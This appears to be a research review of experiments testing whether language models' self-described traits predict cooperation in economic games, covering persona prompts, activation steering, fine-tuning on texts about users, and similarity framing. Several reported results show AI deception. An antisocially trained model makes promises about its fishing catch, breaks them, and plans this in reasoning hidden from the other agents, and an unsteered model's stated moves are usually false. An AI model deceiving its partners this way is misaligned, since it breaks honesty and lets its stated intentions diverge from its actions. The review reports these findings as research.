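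Researchers could ask a similar question about an economic game: "How many tokens must your partner gain for you to give up one?" In the invented public goods game, the giver loses 0.6 tokens for every 0.8 the partner gains. A model whose answer is below 1.33 should therefore contribute, and one whose answer is higher should not. Researchers could compare this answer directly with the model's choices, which they could not do with a rating of generosity.

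## Experiments that change the trait or the relationship to the partner

A model that describes itself as agreeable may cooperate for reasons other than agreeableness. Its developer may have trained it to describe itself warmly and, separately, to go along with what users want. To find out whether a trait drives choices, researchers have to change the trait and see whether the model's choices change. They have done this by describing a character in the prompt, altering the model's internal activity during the game, and training the model on new text. They have also changed what they tell the model about its partner.

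A change in play shows that the intervention affects choices. It doesn't show that a questionnaire would have detected the change unless the researchers also gave one to the altered model, and few did.

### Personality profiles in the prisoner's dilemma

In 2023, Phelps and Russell gave GPT-3.5 descriptions of cooperative, competitive, altruistic and selfish characters and had it play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The descriptions shifted its play somewhat in the expected direction, but the model adapted poorly to its partners, cooperating more with defectors and less with cooperators.

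In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in Large Language Model agents* (*Scientific Reports*, 2026), Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues first gave GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5 a 44-item Big Five inventory 20 times each. The models then played ten-round games against five programmed partners. One partner always cooperated, one always defected and one chose at random. The other two started by cooperating, but one then copied the model's last move and the other never cooperated again once the model had defected.

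Without a persona, the three models had almost the same agreeableness scores (4.24, 4.27 and 4.27 out of 5, compared with 3.66 for people), so agreeableness can't explain the differences in how they played. GPT-3.5-turbo cooperated more than the others with the partners that defected or chose at random. GPT-5 often defected in the last round against partners that had cooperated until then.

Sakai and colleagues then put each model's own scores into the game prompt, with a sentence explaining each score and an instruction to take the profile into account. Cooperation stayed about the same or rose. GPT-5 now cooperated nearly 100% of the time with the three partners that would cooperate as long as it did. Defecting only in the last of the ten rounds would have made its cooperation rate 90%, so it had mostly stopped doing that. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o cooperated more with the random partner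 too, which lowered their expected score, because cooperating with that partner earns 1.5 points on average and defecting earns 3.

If the questionnaire had measured a trait that already guided how the models played, giving them the profile should have made little difference. Their play changed, which suggests that the profile worked as a new instruction.

In their last experiment, Sakai and colleagues changed one trait at a time to 1 or 5. With agreeableness at 1, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never cooperated with any partner. Changing the other traits had little effect. They conclude that agreeableness is the dominant influence on cooperation. In people, agreeableness correlates only weakly with cooperation in social dilemmas (0.07), so such a complete effect in models is a reason to check the wording.

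The prompt described a model with the lowest agreeableness as "strongly prioritizing self-interest" and one with the highest as "highly cooperative and trusting", and the two moves in the game were called "Cooperate" and "Defect". Agreeableness was the only one of the five traits whose description mentioned cooperation or self-interest. Low conscientiousness, for example, meant being spontaneous and flexible. All three models had already scored above 4.5 on openness, so raising it to 5 changed the number in the prompt but not the description. The researchers did not repeat the questionnaire after changing the profiles.

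Paraphrasing a profile doesn't solve this problem. *NetworkGames* (2025) found that characters based on Myers-Briggs personality types kept similar relative tendencies to cooperate when the researchers switched to the official descriptions of the types, but two descriptions of a competitive character both amount to instructions to compete.

### Selfishness profiles in the ultimatum game

In *When artificial minds negotiate*, Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2026) gave 17 open models, with 1 to 20 billion parameters, personas at five levels of selfishness. At level 1, the character rarely harms others and puts fairness before personal gain. At level 5, it ruthlessly pursues its own interests and is willing to harm others for gain. In the ultimatum game, proposers could split €40 evenly or keep €32 and offer €8. Responders could accept the €8 or leave both players with nothing.

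| Choice | Level 1 (least selfish) | Level 3 | Level 5 (most selfish) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offered an even split | 91% | 42% | 17% |
| Accepted €8 out of €40 | 69% | 92% | 75% |

The personas changed offers far more than they changed acceptance. In Hilbig and Thielmann's study of people, even splits fell from 90% among the least selfish participants to 34% among the most selfish, and acceptance of the unfair offer fell by 76 percentage points.

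As selfishness rose, the models' written justifications in both roles mentioned fairness less and personal gain more, even when decisions to accept or reject changed little. Ferraz and colleagues interpret this as compliance in language without a matching change in motivation.

Another explanation is that the personas didn't make clear what a responder should do. A ruthless character would take the €8, but might also reject it to punish the proposer, and a fair-minded character might reject an unfair offer or accept it to avoid harming the proposer. The researchers tested this partly by rewriting the personas for five of the models to spell out what each level implied for the payoffs. The correlation between selfishness and acceptance went from −0.29 to 0.46. Responders were more likely to make the selfish choice when the persona made it clear, but their acceptance rates moved further from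 people's.

The study did not include a questionnaire, so it can't show whether the models would have described themselves as selfish.

### Giving a model someone's earlier choices

A prompt can also convey a character through choices. In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, the researchers showed eight models six allocation choices that a person had made between themselves and someone else. The prompt also gave the resulting social value orientation as an angle:

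angle = arctan((average points for the other − 50) / (average points for oneself − 50))

Someone who always takes the most points for themselves, and is generous only when it doesn't reduce their own points, averages 92.5 points for themselves and 55.8 for the other person. This gives an angle of about 8 degrees. Angles between about 22 and 57 degrees count as cooperative.

The models, which included GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Llama-3.3-70B, then played a game in which two players alternate between taking or passing a growing pot. A player who takes gets 75% of the pot and ends the game. Across 56 profiles from real participants, more prosocial profiles generally made the models less likely to take, except on the last turn of a version in which passing would leave both players with nothing. There, prosocial profiles made taking slightly more likely, which is the choice a player who cares about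 the other should make. The moves were called X and Y, so the models weren't just matching the word "cooperative" to a move of the same name.

The profiles reduced the average error between the models' choices and people's by 25% in that version and by 36% in a version that ended in an even split. In the first version, though, a player who tossed a coin at every turn would still have matched people better than six of the eight models did.

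The researchers also measured the models' own orientation by having them make the six allocation choices without a profile, so this measure reflects revealed preferences rather than self-reports. This orientation showed no relation to how the models played by default. That is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because with eight models a correlation has to reach about 0.71 to be significant. Reversing the order of the options also changed the measurements, and GPT-5.4 went from selfish to prosocial when asked to predict a participant's choice instead of making its own.

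The same eight models therefore followed a preference given in the prompt, but the preferences measured without such a prompt did little to predict how they played.

### Why a persona can work like an instruction

In the tests of broad traits by Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, an agreeable persona greatly increased self-reported agreeableness but barely affected sycophancy. The personas in the games changed behaviour much more, probably because they were more specific about what to do. An instruction to put self-interest first largely determines the choice when one move earns the model more at its partner's expense. But an agreeable persona leaves open whether the model should change its answer to a moral dilemma when a user disagrees, because agreeable people can also be honest.

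The ultimatum game provides the best evidence for this explanation, because the same models received the same personas in both roles. Offers changed a lot when the persona had a clear implication for them, and acceptance changed in the expected direction once the researchers supplied a clear implication for it. The explanation also fits the study by Abels and colleagues, where models followed extreme descriptions of their priorities more closely than moderate ones. Ferraz and colleagues suggest that safety training may also have kept responders from following the most selfish personas, which is compatible with this explanation.

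These results show that models can connect a description of social preferences to the moves in a game, at least when the description is clear. This rules out one reason why an unprompted self-report might fail to predict play. A developer who writes a generous character into the system prompt can reasonably expect it to affect how the model shares money, though the effect needs testing in each game.

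When a model assigned a selfish persona plays selfishly, it is following a description in its prompt, which does not show that its usual description of itself is accurate. When a model answers a questionnaire without a persona and plays the game in a new conversation, the game prompt contains no description to follow, so any relation between its answers and its choices has to come from its training.

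### Steering a model's internal activations

Researchers can also change a model's behaviour without adding a persona to the game prompt. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. To find the numbers associated with a trait, researchers compare the activations produced by contrasting prompts, such as descriptions of agreeable and disagreeable characters. The difference gives a direction, v. During the game, they add a multiple of it to the model's activations, h:

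steered activations = h + k × v

A positive k strengthens the trait and a negative k weakens it. In *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering*, Ong, Lye and colleagues (2025) steered each of the Big Five traits in Mistral-Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model, with k set to 3.5 and −3.5. The model then played a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

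| Behaviour (median rate) | Unsteered | Steered towards agreeableness |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated with a partner that always defected | 0.00 | 0.44 |
| Forgave a random partner that returned to cooperation | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| Retaliated after a random partner defected | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Did not do what it had announced (partner described as altruistic) | 0.70 | 0.00 |

Steering towards conscientiousness also reduced broken announcements, to 0.10 with the same partner. The unsteered model's announcement of its next move was usually false, while the agreeable version's was usually true. The accuracy of a model's statements about its own choices can therefore change along with the choices.

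When the researchers steered both players towards agreeableness, the pair served 60% fewer years in prison than an unsteered pair. In this game, players serve six years in total if both defect and two if both cooperate, so going from constant defection to constant cooperation would cut the total by about 67%. But agreeable players did badly individually because less agreeable partners exploited them.

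This is better evidence than a persona prompt that something inside the model can affect cooperation across many rounds. But the directions came from prompts about the traits, so steering may give the model much the same information as a persona prompt. If the "agreeable" prompts implied cooperation, the direction would include it. Ong and colleagues steered only one model in these games, and they judged the effects by its play without relating that play to questionnaire answers. A further study could give the steered model a questionnaire and test whether the change in its score predicts the change in its cooperation.

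### Training models to trust or distrust people

Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, changed models through training and then measured both their self-reports and their play. They generated matched sets of news articles, research papers, forum threads and similar documents about 1,625 everyday tasks for which people use AI assistants. The prosocial set described most users as wanting to help others, and the antisocial set described most users as wanting to exploit others. Two further sets described users as mainly pursuing their own legitimate goals or just wanting to finish the task.

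The researchers trained a separate copy of Qwen3-32B on each of these sets of over 12,000 documents and repeated the training with three random seeds. They also ran the experiments on OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct. The documents described users rather than the model's own character, and the game prompts contained no persona, so the models were not instructed to be trusting or suspicious.

Antisocial training lowered scores on a six-item questionnaire about general trust in people. In the trust game, where models started with $10, antisocial Qwen models expected less back than prosocial ones and sent less to people and to AI users. So reported trust, expected returns and transfers all differed in the same direction among the trained models.

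But with no record of the partner's past behaviour, both the prosocial and the antisocial Qwen models sent more than the original model. Judging by the questionnaire scores alone, the antisocial models should have sent less. Training on any set of documents may have increased transfers, in addition to the effect of what the documents said about users. OLMo's transfers to an unfamiliar person followed the expected order, at $3.40 for the prosocial model, $2.30 for the original and $1.10 for the antisocial model. Yet antisocial OLMo expected slightly more back than prosocial OLMo ($13.20 compared with $12.60), so lower expectations can't explain why it sent less.

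Kumar and colleagues also showed the Qwen models a record of the partner's exchanges with earlier players. The table gives the average amounts sent.

| Other player | Record shown | Prosocial models sent | Antisocial models sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Three exchanges, little returned | $0 | $0 |
| Person | Ten exchanges, little returned | $4.30 | $0.08 |
| Random device | Ten exchanges, little returned | $5.40 | $7.19 |
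| Person | Ten exchanges, generous returns | about $8.60 | $7.30 |
| User of an AI assistant | Ten exchanges, generous returns | about $8.60 | $3.70 |
| Random device | Ten exchanges, generous returns | $8.90 | $9.00 |

A good record for the partner increased transfers in both groups. With a bad record, the prosocial models sent nothing after three poor exchanges but $4.30 after ten. More evidence that the partner keeps the money should not make sending it more attractive, so these transfers are hard to interpret as well-founded trust.

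The antisocial models' distrust was specific to people. They sent almost nothing to a person with a bad record, but sent most of their money when a random device with the same record decided how much to return. The difference was smaller in OLMo. With generous AI users, the two groups of Qwen models expected similar returns ($14.90 and $15.20), but the antisocial models sent less than half as much as the other group. Asking the models only what they expected the partner to do would not have revealed this difference.

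In another experiment, five agents shared a lake with 100 tons of fish. The remaining stock doubled each month, up to 100 tons, so the agents could each catch 10 tons a month indefinitely. Groups of five original models sustained the stock for 12 months in all five runs. When one antisocial model replaced an original one, none of the 15 groups lasted that long. The antisocial model promised the others that it would limit its catch, then exceeded its own limit in 82% of the months that followed a promise. It often described the deception beforehand in plans the others couldn't see. A model's stated intentions can therefore depend heavily on who will read them.

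When one model was replaced with a prosocial one, 14 of 15 groups lasted the full year. But groups of only prosocial models lasted the year in just 6 of 15 runs, fewer than groups of the original models. The training probably made the models play worse for some reason unrelated to their view of people.

Kumar and colleagues tested several other explanations. Training on text about misaligned AI, or on stories of misfortune that was nobody's fault, didn't produce the same pattern of beliefs and behaviour, so it is more likely that the descriptions of users mattered. The experiment shows that training can change a model's reported trust and its transfers together, which could produce a correlation between them across models. It also shows that the correlation could break down when other effects of training change the transfers but not the questionnaire answers.

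### Telling a model that its partner is itself

The experiments so far changed the player, but Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, changed what the player was told about its partner. GPT-4o played a 20-round public goods game with Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played one with Qwen3-235B. In some games, the prompt said the partner was "another AI agent", and in others it falsely said the partner was the same model as the player. Long and Teplica did not ask the models how close they felt to the partner.

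Each player received 10 points per round and chose how many to contribute. The table shows how much the average contribution changed when the prompt named the partner as the player's own model. Both players had the same goal in each case. The researchers ran the games with two versions of the prompt.

| Model | Collective goal, first prompt | Neutral, first prompt | Selfish goal, first prompt | Collective goal, reworded | Neutral, reworded | Selfish goal, reworded |
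|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | +0.5 | +3.0 | −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | +0.5 | +3.3 | −0.3 | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | +0.2 | +2.0 | +0.4 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | −2.8 | +0.1 | +2.6 | −0.1 | −0.4 | −0.6 |

With the first prompt, models instructed to maximise their own payoff contributed two to three points more when they were told that they were playing themselves. (One passage in the paper reports a decrease, but the published differences show an increase.) Models instructed to prioritise collective welfare contributed less. If the name had simply made the models give more weight to the partner's payoff, contributions should have risen in both cases.

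The selfish models' behaviour makes sense if they expected the partner to choose as they did. The pot is multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally, so a contributed point returns only 0.8 to the player who gives it. But if both players always contribute the same amount c, each ends the round with

10 − c + (1.6 × 2c)/2 = 10 + 0.6c

A selfish player that expects its partner to match its contribution should therefore contribute everything. Since the game had 20 rounds, the models may also have expected a copy of themselves to be a reliable partner.

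The effect did not replicate in the second version, in which the researchers reworded the prompt, stopped repeating the rules every round and no longer asked for reasons. Most differences shrank to half a point or less, and some changed sign. Under those conditions, anything the model inferred about the partner from its own name had little effect on its choices.

### Caring about the partner or expecting the same choice

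In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar they were to their partner, from 0% to 100%, before a single prisoner's dilemma with no future rounds. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o almost always defected. As the stated similarity rose, six models, including Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, went from always defecting to always cooperating, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%.

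A player needs no concern for the partner to behave like this. Suppose that a selfish player reads the score as s, the probability that the partner will make the same move. With the payoffs used earlier for the prisoner's dilemma (3, 0, 5 and 1), cooperating is worth 3s on average, while defecting is worth

s + 5(1 − s) = 5 − 4s

Cooperation is better when s is above 5/7, or about 71%. The threshold depends on the payoffs, but a selfish player who reasons this way will switch to cooperating at some level of similarity.

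This reasoning is controversial. Under evidential decision theory, a player should treat its own choice as evidence of what a similar partner will choose. Under causal decision theory, the player's move can't affect the partner's, so defecting earns more whatever the partner does. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level of similarity, and its reasoning often followed causal decision theory. Claude Haiku 4.5 fitted neither theory, cooperating 70% of the time at 80% similarity but never at 100%.

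The models' written reasoning also suggests that they cooperated because they expected similar partners to choose as they did, rather than because they cared about them. Another language model checked the reasoning for 17 possible justifications. Maximising one's own payoff was important for all the models. The argument that similar players will choose alike appeared more often as similarity rose, in up to 96% of cases, while concern for the players' joint welfare was mostly absent. Written reasoning may leave out the real cause of a choice, but here it agrees with how most of the models played. Kundu and colleagues report that Za and colleagues also found that cooperation depended on whether a model expected its partner to reason alike, rather than on whether the partner was the same model.

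Some models also cooperated when the similarity score carried no useful information. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to scores supposedly based on random dice rolls or coin tosses. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B mostly ignored such scores, but at 100% similarity they still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively. A high score may therefore act partly as a cue to cooperate, regardless of what it measures.

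The researchers also had five models rate their similarity to one another after reading each other's answers and reasoning on test questions. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to a self-report about a partner. The ratings were generally high and depended more on which model gave them than on which model was rated. On a very hard exam, the models' answers agreed so rarely that scores based on actual agreement produced almost no cooperation. When the models' own ratings replaced those scores, the players achieved about 62% of the possible gain from cooperating. But the researchers put the ratings into the game prompt, so the experiment doesn't show whether a rating would predict play if the player couldn't see it.

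A scale of closeness to the partner would face the same ambiguity. A model might report feeling close to a copy of itself but cooperate with it only because it expects the copy to make the same move. Researchers could separate closeness from this expectation by having the model divide money with the same partner in a dictator game, where expecting the recipient to think alike gives a selfish model no reason to share.
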